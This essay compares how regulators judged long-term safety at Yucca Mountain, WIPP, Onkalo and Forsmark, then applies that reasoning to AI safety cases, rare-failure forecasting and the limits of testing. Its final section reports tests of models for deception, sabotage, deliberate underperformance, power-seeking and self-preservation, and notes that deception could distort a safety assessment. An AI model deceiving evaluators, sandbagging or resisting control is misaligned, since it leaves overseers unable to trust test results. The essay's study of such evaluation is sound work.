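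The wording of NRC's rules does differ. For Yucca Mountain, according to FindLaw's *Purpose and nature of findings*, the demonstration "must take uncertainties and gaps in knowledge into account". Under the older rule for other repositories, which FindLaw lists under the same title, it "may" do so, provided NRC can still find reasonable assurance. "Must" could mean that DOE has to address the gaps, or that NRC has to make allowances for them. In practice the choice of phrase probably mattered less than the evidence, since neither standard sets a limit on how much doubt about Alloy 22 a commissioner can accept.

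Nevada also argued that NRC's rule would let the commissioners approve construction despite strong evidence that the repository would not comply, because the rule required them only to "consider" whether it would. The court did not examine this argument because Nevada had not raised it while NRC was writing the rule. EPA's rule is stricter and requires DOE to demonstrate a reasonable expectation of compliance before NRC may issue a licence. But DOE would need separate permission to bring in waste, and a lawyer could argue that EPA's requirement applied only at that stage.

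### Nearly 300 objections

DOE submitted its roughly 8,600-page application on June 3, 2008, and NRC accepted it for review that September. Nevada and other parties then filed contentions, which are specific claims that an application is wrong or incomplete. To get a hearing, a contention had to be relevant to the decision and have some support in facts or expert opinion. In May 2009 three NRC licensing boards admitted nearly 300 contentions, most of them from Nevada, without deciding whether they were correct.

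The Obama administration opposed the project, and in March 2010 DOE asked to withdraw the application "with prejudice", which would have prevented it from applying again. DOE called Yucca Mountain "not a workable option" and wanted to look for alternatives, but it did not claim that the site was unsafe or the application flawed.

In June 2010, a licensing board refused to let DOE withdraw the application, reasoning that Congress had told NRC to decide on it and DOE could not prevent that. The commissioners split evenly when they reviewed the refusal, so it stood. But Congress had stopped funding the review, and the board suspended the case in September 2011. The staff published their work so far as three technical reports, which contained no conclusion about compliance, according to POWER's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*.

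### *In re Aiken County*

Aiken County, South Carolina, contains part of a federal site that stores waste from nuclear weapons production, some of which was meant for Yucca Mountain. The county, along with South Carolina, Washington State and others, asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring officials to carry out a legal duty.

The court granted it on August 13, 2013, by two votes to one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the deadline for a decision had passed and that NRC still had about $11 million to spend on the review. He held that the executive branch could not ignore a statute because it disagreed with the policy, and that NRC could not stop work on the grounds that Congress might provide no more money. NRC had to continue until the money ran out or Congress changed the law.

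The ruling required NRC to keep working towards a decision, but left it free to reject the application. Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented. He thought $11 million was far too little to finish reviewing the application, and expected NRC to spend it on unpacking its files and packing them up again. He was right that the money would not pay for a licensing decision, and NRC left the hearing suspended, but the staff were able to use it to finish their safety report.

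### What the staff found

On October 16, 2014, the staff published their conclusions about the period after closure in the third volume of NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014). They found, "with reasonable expectation", that DOE had demonstrated compliance with NRC's requirements for that period. In particular, they found that the repository had multiple barriers, that DOE's performance assessment met the rules, and that the projected results were within the limits for individual dose, human intrusion and groundwater.

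The staff examined DOE's case rather than building a complete rival to it. They read the application, as DOE had updated it in February 2009, and sent DOE requests for more information. Under the 2003 review plan, they concentrated on what mattered most to public health and ran their own detailed analyses where they thought these necessary. The same notice describes the aim as reviewing each area to the level needed "to confirm" the analyses. The staff were well prepared because NRC had spent years developing its own model of the repository with the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, and had used it to learn which parts of the system most affected the dose.

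In this kind of review, the staff can find a weak argument, a missing process or a result that doesn't follow from its inputs. They are less able to find a bad measurement, because they depended on DOE for much of the laboratory and field data. Reviewing documents cannot replace new experiments such as Sandia's repeat of the corrosion tests, which revealed an effect of acid that the original data had not shown.

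The staff also had to apply the rules as written, so they could not consider whether people might one day farm closer to the mountain, or whether one accidental borehole in a million years was too few. They found that the evidence satisfied NRC's test, and that finding is no better a guide to safety than the test is.

### Why they advised against construction

The staff finished the report on January 29, 2015, and recommended that the commissioners not authorize construction. According to POWER, this was because DOE had not met certain requirements for land and water rights, and nobody had completed a required supplement to its environmental impact statement.

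The federal government already owned the land, but DOE did not control all of it. Some was part of an Air Force range, and some was public land under another department. DOE had to obtain permanent control and clear the land of other people's legal rights, such as mining claims and rights of way. Only Congress could transfer the land permanently, and it had not done so. DOE also needed water to build and run the repository, but Nevada's State Engineer had refused its application for permanent water rights.

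These requirements mattered because a valid mining claim could give somebody a right to dig near the waste, and the safety case assumed that DOE would control the site until closure and for as long as possible afterwards. But the missing rights had no bearing on how fast the packages would corrode. Supporters of the project could therefore accurately quote the October finding, and opponents the January recommendation. Some members of Congress had called the October volume "game-changing".

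It changed less than they hoped, because a staff finding is not a licence. In the hearing, NRC's staff would have been one of the parties, and the boards could have rejected their conclusions after Nevada's witnesses testified.

| Step towards a decision on construction | Position |
|---|---|
| Staff safety review | Finished in January 2015 |
| Land and water rights | DOE has not obtained them |
| Supplement to the environmental impact statement | NRC's staff finished it themselves in May 2016 |
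| Hearing on nearly 300 contentions | Suspended since September 2011 |
| Decision by the commissioners | None |

The missing hearing matters most for judging the evidence. The boards never took testimony on the admitted contentions, so DOE's scientists never had to defend the million-year calculation under cross-examination by Nevada's lawyers, nor did Nevada's scientists have to defend their criticisms. Some of the contentions may have been weak, and others may have concerned errors too small to bring the dose near the limit, but without a hearing, nobody has established which ones were serious. The staff's finding is good evidence that competent reviewers outside DOE considered DOE's case adequate, but the staff's review is the only part of the licensing process that tested the whole case.

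### The search for other sites

The project was still stalled in November 2026. In *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States*, a Congressional Research Service analysis from that month, Lance Larson (2026) counted 80 sites storing the waste, 26 of which no longer had a working reactor to bring in revenue. DOE had promised to start collecting spent fuel in 1998, and the government had paid $12.2 billion in judgments.

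In July 2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) described a set of "legislative principles" circulating in Congress. The White House wanted to change federal law so that DOE could look beyond Yucca Mountain and work with states willing to store the waste. It needs Congress to do this because the 1987 amendments directed DOE to study only Yucca Mountain as a repository.

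A day later, DOE named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses". It had received 28 applications from 26 states. DOE's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) lists making, enriching and reprocessing fuel, and the "final disposition" of used fuel, among the possible activities. According to the Associated Press' *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026), the five states agreed to accept waste from around the country in return for federal help with nuclear energy and jobs.

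In early December DOE chose three of them, Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, to begin drafting host agreements (Patel 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). Idaho was not chosen, and its officials were contacting DOE (Erblat and Merzbach 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*). A draft agreement is a very early step. DOE studied Yucca Mountain for more than two decades before it applied for a licence.

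Nevada's members of Congress are trying to make the change permanent. The Jobs, Not Waste Act, which the state's two senators announced in August, would forbid any designation of Yucca Mountain as a repository. It would also order a study of other uses for the site and the jobs they might create, according to Portuondo. By October, Representative Dina Titus and other Nevada Democrats had reintroduced legislation to end the mountain's role as the country's sole repository site (Boger, 2026, *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*).

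### The rules for a repository elsewhere

NRC's Yucca Mountain rules apply only to that site, according to their current text in eCFR. A repository for the same waste in Utah would come under the general rules that EPA and NRC wrote in the 1980s and later amended. NRC's general rules use "reasonable assurance" and keep the separate tests for each barrier, which NRC dropped for Yucca Mountain. EPA's general rules require a "reasonable expectation", but their limits apply for only 10,000 years. The court struck down that period for Yucca Mountain because of a 1992 law that applies to no other site, so the million-year requirement would not automatically apply in Utah.

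Neither agency appears to have proposed new standards for other repositories by early December 2026, although NRC was changing related rules. In June it proposed a way to dispose of "greater than Class C" waste, the most radioactive kind of low-level waste, according to *NRC Charts a Disposal Path for Nuclear Waste* (Aaron Larson, 2026). By late August it was preparing to adopt its July proposal to stop requiring that radiation exposure be kept to a minimum, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

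If Congress opens the search to other states without ordering new standards, DOE could apply to license a repository with no dose limit after year 10,000. At Yucca Mountain, DOE's projected dose was still rising at year one million.

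## How other repositories were judged

EPA has applied its general rules to one deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which it certified in 1998. Finland licensed a repository for spent fuel in October 2026, and Sweden is building one. The agencies in these countries could not observe the distant future either, but they limited different quantities, accepted different evidence and made different plans for checking their decisions later.

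### WIPP's limit on releases

WIPP holds nuclear weapons waste that contains plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. It lies about 650 metres down, in salt more than 200 million years old. Congress had EPA both write the standard and judge compliance, so NRC had no part in the decision.

The main standard is EPA's cap on total releases over 10,000 years, which sets a limit for each substance. In the appendix that CustomsMobile reprints, it tells DOE to divide each projected release (Q) by its limit (L) and add the results:

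total = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + Q₃/L₃ + …

If plutonium reaches 40 percent of its limit and americium 30 percent, the total is 0.7. *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the total to have less than 1 chance in 10 of exceeding 1 and less than 1 chance in 1,000 of exceeding 10.

These tests treat rare disasters differently than a limit on the mean would. Suppose one repository has a 5 percent chance of a total of 8 and otherwise leaks nothing. It passes with an average total of 0.4. A second repository, with a 1 in 500 chance of a total of 12, fails even though its average is only 0.024. But a third, with a 1 in 1,100 chance of a total of 1,000, would pass, because neither test measures how far a release exceeds ten times the limit.

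EPA also set a numerical level of confidence, which the "reasonable expectation" standard for Yucca Mountain lacks. DOE calculates a curve of release probabilities for each set of uncertain inputs. The criteria, as reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, require DOE to show with 95 percent statistical confidence that the average of these curves meets the standard. DOE must also calculate enough curves to have a 95 percent chance that the highest exceeds the 99th percentile. With n random sets of inputs, that requires 1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n must be at least 299. This confidence covers only sampling error, so DOE could reach it with a mistaken model.

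A limit on releases can be applied without assuming a hypothetical resident with a fixed diet, though EPA has separate limits for individual doses and groundwater at WIPP. Human behaviour still matters because the plant is in an area with oil and gas. DOE must assume that people will keep drilling at the average rate of the past 100 years, and this rate affects the result more than anything else. Rodney Ewing, a mineralogist who had reviewed the science at both WIPP and Yucca Mountain, thought it unfortunate that the judgment of a site's safety rested on such an assumption rather than on the properties of the rock (Ewing 2011, *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*).

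### Recertification and the 2014 accident

Congress requires EPA to recertify WIPP every five years while it operates. EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* lists decisions in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. In 2023 EPA changed the schedule and gave DOE until November 26, 2026, to file the next application.

DOE has to submit a performance assessment each time it applies for recertification, so new data can change the calculation. But EPA (2006) explained that recertification examines changes at the plant and does not reconsider the decision to open it. The law also rules out judicial review, so opponents can comment on an application but can't ask a court to overturn the result.

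On February 14, 2014, a waste drum burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter, and DOE's investigators concluded that the mixture had heated itself until the drum broke open. A little plutonium and americium reached the surface through the ventilation system, and about 20 workers received small internal doses. A truck had caught fire underground nine days earlier. The two events stopped disposal for nearly three years, as EPA noted when it recertified the plant in 2022.

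The accident does not show that the 10,000-year projection is wrong, because the contamination escaped through open tunnels and shafts while fans were running. DOE will seal those openings at closure and expects the salt to creep inwards and enclose the waste. In 2011, when WIPP had a clean operating record, Ewing had cautioned that moving waste underground without exposing anyone was a success on a human timescale but did not yet make WIPP a successful repository.

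The accident does cast doubt on the long-term calculation's assumption that the drums contain what DOE's records list. One laboratory packed a drum with a dangerous mixture, and nobody stopped it from going underground. Yucca Mountain's assessment also depended on careful work, especially in making and placing the drip shields. A few years of operation can reveal little about slow corrosion but can show how often an organisation makes mistakes in such work.

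According to EPA's *WIPP News*, DOE also lost about two panels (blocks of disposal rooms) and asked to replace them. EPA (2025) had concerns about several of DOE's inputs, so it ran its own analysis with adjusted values. In that analysis, the mean releases stayed below the limits, and EPA approved the new panels.

### Finland's two kinds of limit

Finland's repository, Onkalo, is about 430 metres down in the bedrock of Olkiluoto island. Posiva, a company owned by two nuclear power producers, will put the fuel there in iron-and-copper canisters surrounded by clay.

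The regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK), set out the limits in *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018). The yearly dose to the most exposed people must stay below 0.1 millisievert (10 mrem) for as long as Posiva can reliably assess human exposure, which must be at least several thousand years. After that, STUK limits how much of each radioactive substance may reach the living environment in a year. For example, the limit is 0.1 gigabecquerels for iodine-129 and 3 for technetium-99. (A gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays a second.) As at WIPP, each release is divided by its limit, and the results must add up to less than one. A yearly release of 0.05 gigabecquerels of iodine-129 and 0.9 of technetium-99 would pass, because 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

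STUK set limits that would keep the effects of releases no greater than those of natural radioactive material in the earth's crust. The limits apply to yearly releases, so they need no end date. They also don't depend on forecasting where people will live in the year 200,000, although Posiva must still calculate illustrative doses for that period.

| | Yucca Mountain | WIPP | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
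| Main limit at first | 15 mrem a year for 10,000 years | Total release over 10,000 years | 10 mrem a year for several thousand years or more |
| Main limit later | 100 mrem a year until year one million | None | Yearly release of each substance |
| Who receives the dose | Someone with the average local diet | Nobody in the main test | A self-sufficient family or small village |
| What must meet the limit | Mean of many model runs | Probability of exceeding the limit | Cautious calculations for each scenario |
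| Future drilling | One borehole, in a separate test | Many boreholes, in the main test | Separate scenarios for rare events |

The Finnish method of calculation differs from the US method as much as the limits do. STUK wants Posiva to choose inputs so that the real releases will almost certainly be lower than the calculated ones. EPA's "reasonable expectation" standard discourages this. The Finnish approach gives a wider margin, but only where scientists know which values are pessimistic.

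Posiva presents these calculations in a safety case, a structured argument that also draws on other evidence. One scenario assumes every barrier works as intended. Others assume one or more barriers perform worse, or that moving rock breaks a canister. Posiva must show that safety does not depend too heavily on any one barrier, and say which assumptions most affect its confidence. Supporting evidence, such as natural analogues and the history of the site, becomes more important as the period lengthens, and beyond a million years the case can rest mainly on it. STUK's *Regulation on the Safety of Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018) also requires the engineered barriers to contain long-lived waste effectively for at least several thousand years. NRC had abandoned a separate test of this kind for Yucca Mountain.

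### Onkalo's licence

Finland gave permission in stages. The government licensed construction in 2015, and work began in late 2016, according to NEI Magazine's *Posiva repository clears safety review*. Posiva applied to operate the repository in December 2021. The ministry in charge wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, but the review took until August 2026. STUK attributed the delay partly to gaps in the documents and changes to the plant. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reported that STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose long-term effects still needed analysis.

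STUK eventually found that the repository met the safety requirements, and the government granted the licence on October 22, 2026. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva can't start operating the repository until it has finished its tests and STUK has inspected the facility. Posiva has given no detailed schedule. It must submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years.

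The repository has room for about 3,300 canisters, and Posiva plans to bury at most 60 a year. Even if Posiva started immediately at that rate, it would have buried no more than 600, or 18 percent, by the time the update is due. If the new safety case revealed a problem, most of the fuel would still be above ground.

### The Swedish court and the copper canisters

Sweden plans to use much the same copper canister at Forsmark. SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, applied for permission in 2011. The radiation safety regulator reviewed the application under nuclear law, and the Land and Environment Court in Nacka reviewed it under environmental law. Both advised the government on January 23, 2018. The regulator recommended approval, but the court said the government should approve the repository only if SKB produced further evidence that the canisters would be safe in the long term.

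The copper shells of the Swedish canisters are five centimetres thick. To last 100,000 years, a shell can lose an average of at most 500 nanometres a year, and to last a million it can lose only 50. The groundwater at the depth of the Forsmark repository contains almost no oxygen, and according to standard chemistry, copper barely reacts with such water. Natural copper has also survived in rock for many millions of years, so the Swedes had a much closer natural analogue than DOE had for Alloy 22. But researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm had reported that copper in oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen, which suggested that it was corroding. SKB disputed this and argued that any such reaction would stop once a tiny amount of hydrogen had built up.

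The court named five uncertainties:

- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pits caused by sulphide
- cracking caused by sulphide and stress
- hydrogen making the copper brittle
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and brittleness

The court found that SKB had not yet shown that the canisters would last, though it did not find that they would fail. It wanted the evidence before the government gave permission, whereas the regulator had been willing to deal with the remaining questions at later stages of its own review.

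SKB submitted more evidence in 2019, and the regulator again supported the design. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and the court issued an environmental permit in October 2024. Construction has been under way since 2025, according to a British government committee's account reposted by nuclear-news (2026). SKB will need further approvals from the regulator before it can bring in fuel.

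At the Swedish court's hearing in 2017, scientists on both sides presented their evidence, which never happened in the Yucca Mountain case. The hearing produced a short list of specific doubts that SKB could investigate. The court's opinion was advisory, and the government made the decision. The court showed that reviewers can find a safety case inadequate without first finding that a projected dose exceeds a limit.

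### Ewing's proposal

Ewing wrote his 2011 paper for the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which advised the government after it abandoned Yucca Mountain. He thought that calculating the dose to a person 18 kilometres from the mountain in a million years damaged the credibility of everyone involved. In his experience, performance assessments gave qualitative results that regulators treated as quantitative. The assessments were too opaque for most scientists to review, and an optimistic assumption about one barrier could make the others look unimportant. For example, while the compliance period was 10,000 years, DOE relied on metal that would last longer than that and did relatively little research on the chemistry of the spent fuel.

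He also objected to writing a standard for one site while DOE was still studying it, because people could suspect EPA of adjusting the rules to fit the site. He called it "an unusual strategy to accept a higher dose in the face of uncertainty".

Another of his criticisms is that ending the compliance period at the peak dose gives a bad repository that leaks early a shorter test than a good one that leaks late. This is a fair objection to such a rule, but it is less convincing against EPA's 2008 limits, which apply for the full million years whenever the peak comes.

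Ewing wanted a single agency to write one standard for all sites before anyone chose a site, and then to enforce it. Under his proposal, DOE would calculate doses a few kilometres from the waste for the first few thousand years and compare them with a limit. It would also have to show that the repository complied without its canisters. Yucca Mountain might well have failed this test, judging by the dose DOE projected for a case in which magma destroyed the waste packages and drip shields.

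For later periods, DOE would make a separate argument about each important substance. It might show that natural iodine would dilute iodine-129, or that the groundwater's chemistry would keep plutonium from moving. It could also cite Oklo in Gabon, where uranium ore sustained natural nuclear reactions about two billion years ago and left a record of how the reaction products moved. DOE would use doses only as illustrations. Ewing acknowledged that this would be "a radical departure from present practice and highly controversial", and that the regulator would need considerable expertise and integrity.

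His proposal is close to international guidance. In Publication 122, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends designing a repository to a limit of 0.3 millisieverts (30 mrem) a year. But for the very long term, it advises using dose and risk criteria to compare options, not to estimate harm to health. Comparing options makes sense when a country has several sites or designs to rank, but after 1987 DOE had only one site.

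### The case for keeping a number

A numerical limit makes it easier to tell when an applicant has failed. DOE's 2002 projection was plainly above the limit that EPA later adopted. If the law had required only a compelling argument about each substance, DOE and Nevada could have disagreed indefinitely about whether the argument was compelling. A number also gives opponents something definite to challenge. Nevada could attack the size of the limit, the choice of average and the inputs to the model. Under Ewing's approach, much more would depend on trusting the regulator.

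But the projection remains uncertain even with a precise limit. An applicant can meet a firm limit by changing its model, and DOE's new assumption about corrosion did much to lower its projected peak. Finland's release limits avoid part of this problem while still giving the regulator a number to enforce. They do not require predicting human behaviour, which is the least reliable part of the dose calculation, but Posiva still has to predict how long the copper will last.

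## What tests of an AI system show about its later behaviour

An AI developer preparing to release a model has a problem much like DOE's. It must use results from a limited set of tests to argue how the model will behave later, in situations it can't fully reproduce. In some ways the developer is better placed, because it can test the actual product, whereas DOE could test only samples of metal and parts of the mountain. The developer will also hear about some failures within days of release. But people will use the model far more often, and in more ways, than the developer can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries (the questions and instructions people send to a model), while released models process billions a day.

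### Safety cases for AI

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed that developers make this argument in a safety case, the kind of structured argument Posiva had to submit in Finland. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published sketches of what one might contain.

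A pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025) has much the same structure. It makes numbered claims, including that the model is weak at deception on complex tasks and that it has no consistent dangerous goals. Under the claim about deception, Anthropic lists tests of the model's ability to sabotage work and to underperform on purpose, but says it is not highly confident that it brought out the model's full abilities. The evidence for the claim about goals includes an audit of the model's behaviour. The report then goes through specific ways the model might cause a catastrophe.

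This layout makes it easier for a critic to find the weakest claim. The two claims work somewhat like the metal and the rock at Yucca Mountain, since a model that can't deceive people could do less harm with bad goals, and a model with good goals would have less reason to deceive people. But the claims are not fully independent, because Anthropic asks under both whether deception could have significantly distorted its assessment, and if it had, both might fail together.

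Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think most safety cases for AI start too late. In most, the developer finishes a system, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and testing is only one step. They want an AI safety case to begin before training, continue until the developer retires the system, and cover such things as how the developer chose its training methods and whether the organisation has a good safety culture. Without this, they warn, safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already made.

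Much of this criticism is fair, and DOE's project is an example of the alternative. DOE began assessing the repository's performance long before it applied for a licence, and strengthened the engineered barriers during those years. But an account of how people built a system is useful evidence only if they understood the effects of their decisions. Metallurgists understand fairly well why chromium protects an alloy, but AI developers know much less about which training decisions lead to which behaviours, so they have to rely more on tests of the finished model.

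### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean record at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. EPA's confidence requirement for WIPP rests on the same arithmetic.

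| Clean tests | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. A rate of 1 in a million means 1,000 failures in a billion uses. That many may be acceptable if each failure is a wrong date in an essay, but not if each is a working recipe for a biological weapon. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

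The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a study of how often models give harmful answers, used 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing each of 309 requests 25 times. If a model refused all of them, the formula would give an upper bound of 1 in 2,575. But if every paraphrase of a request always got the same result, there would be only 309 independent tests, and the bound would be about 1 in 100.

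It also assumes that the tests resemble the model's later use. Suppose 1 percent of real queries are of a kind that nobody thought to test, and the model fails on one in 100 of those. It would then fail at least once in every 10,000 uses overall, or 100,000 times in a billion, and a billion clean tests on the other 99 percent of queries would not reveal the problem. Drawing the tests at random from real queries, for example during a limited trial release, would help, but Jones and colleagues point out that use can change after the trial. No regulation can fix what people will ask a chatbot next year, whereas EPA could set by regulation how the hypothetical resident of Amargosa Valley would eat and drink for a million years.

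### Forecasting rare failures

A developer that can't run a billion tests might still learn more from each test it runs. A model often gives different answers to the same query, so a request it refuses today may produce a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth try. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the chance of a bad answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimated it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful text. A developer can therefore estimate how close a model is to failing on a query even if it has never failed on that query in testing.

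Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵇ

where C and b are constants, which they fitted to the ten highest values in the test set. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

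To test the method, the researchers generated large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small sample of the queries and checked them against a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider set of trials, some starting from only 100 queries, 72 percent were within a factor of ten and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, forecast too low a risk 72 percent of the time.

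A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error in the wider set was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28 percent must have been off by an average of at least (1.7 − 0.72)/0.28 = 3.5 powers, a factor of about 3,000. The method did better on multiple-choice questions that gave the model a chance to seek power or preserve itself. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, reports that forecast probabilities on these questions were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

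The summary compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and calculating how cold it is further down. DOE's corrosion estimates were also extrapolations, but nobody could check them over the full period they covered, whereas Jones and colleagues could run the larger set of queries and compare the results with their forecasts. However, their checks reached at most 900 times the size of the test set, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assumed that the tests and the later queries came from the same source, and that people trying to misuse the model would not change their approach after seeing what failed, as real attackers do.

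Later research has mostly focused on reducing the computation needed for the estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks* uses importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The study used its estimates for 30 percent of its queries to predict the worst risk in the other 70 percent. The predictions were reliable, but the second set was only about twice as large as the first. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a small open model with a less safe version of itself and needed a thirtieth as many samples as ordinary testing.

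*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model and keeps the forecasting method fixed. During training, it repeatedly splits a set of tasks into a small group and a large one, and adjusts the model so that its results on the small group better predict its worst result on the large one. DOE reasoned similarly when it chose to build stronger barriers instead of studying the rock for longer. In both cases, making the system easier to predict can be more practical than learning to predict it as it is. But the AI forecast covers only the kind of failure the developer chose to measure.

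Rare failures are hard to measure even for developers with good data on real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI simulates a model's release to estimate how often a behaviour will occur, and that this simulation becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Why crash tests work

All these methods use data from the model without explaining why it fails. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators need that explanation, because a test is useful to them only if a causal theory connects its result to what will happen later. Their main example is the crash test. The force on a car equals its mass times its deceleration, and a slower crash involves less deceleration. A car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometres an hour should therefore protect them in similar crashes at 30, even if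 nobody tested it at that speed. Similarly, medical researchers use a theory of how body weight affects a dose to work out which patients a trial must include.

For a modern AI model, they argue, no such theory exists. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the data, and the model may rely on any pattern that works. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help" and no safe one does, a toy that has learned only to refuse requests containing "help" gets a perfect score. It would still tell a child how to build a bomb if the request didn't contain that word. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a test set of any size indicates how a model will behave. For high-risk uses, they want a human to approve the model's decisions. For other uses, they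 say developers should define how the system can fail and tell users that those failures can't be ruled out.

The conclusion is too strong, because the 3/n bound requires no theory of how a model works. If the toy's tests were a large random sample of what children ask it, requests without "help" would appear among them about as often as in real use, and the bound would hold. Medicine also depends heavily on statistics of this kind, and Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that approved drugs sometimes have side effects that nobody can explain. A causal theory adds a reason to extend a result to conditions that nobody sampled, which a regulator needs when a system's use is likely to change.

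DOE, by contrast, had causal theories for nearly everything, from the chemistry of oxide films to the flow of water through rock, but few observations over periods long enough to test them. Some of the theories were wrong, including the belief that most water moved slowly through the rock's pores. A causal theory makes it possible to extrapolate, but the extrapolation is only as reliable as the theory.

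### Hard problems and easy questions

People often apply the reasoning of the crash test to AI without noticing. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can nearly always count the mugs in a photograph, so people tend to assume the same of a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models attempted every question six times each.

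The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, 16 answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. The last column of the table shows what the result would have been if every answer had the same chance of being right, independent of the others.

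| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16, if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did much better than the last column because their errors were concentrated in a minority of the questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a test can reveal the occasional errors, but a developer will find the consistent ones only if the test includes the questions that cause them.

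It is hard to know in advance which question a model will fail. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. In one group of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three drew only 11 between them. Human intuition was a poor guide too, because the types of question that people found hardest tended to be the ones that models found easiest. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but they were good at counting objects, which was among the models' weakest areas.

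These results support Stanovsky and colleagues' point that success on one task is poor evidence of success on similar tasks. They don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had got it wrong. The set therefore contains far more difficult cases than a random sample of queries. The human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly.

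### When training hides the evidence

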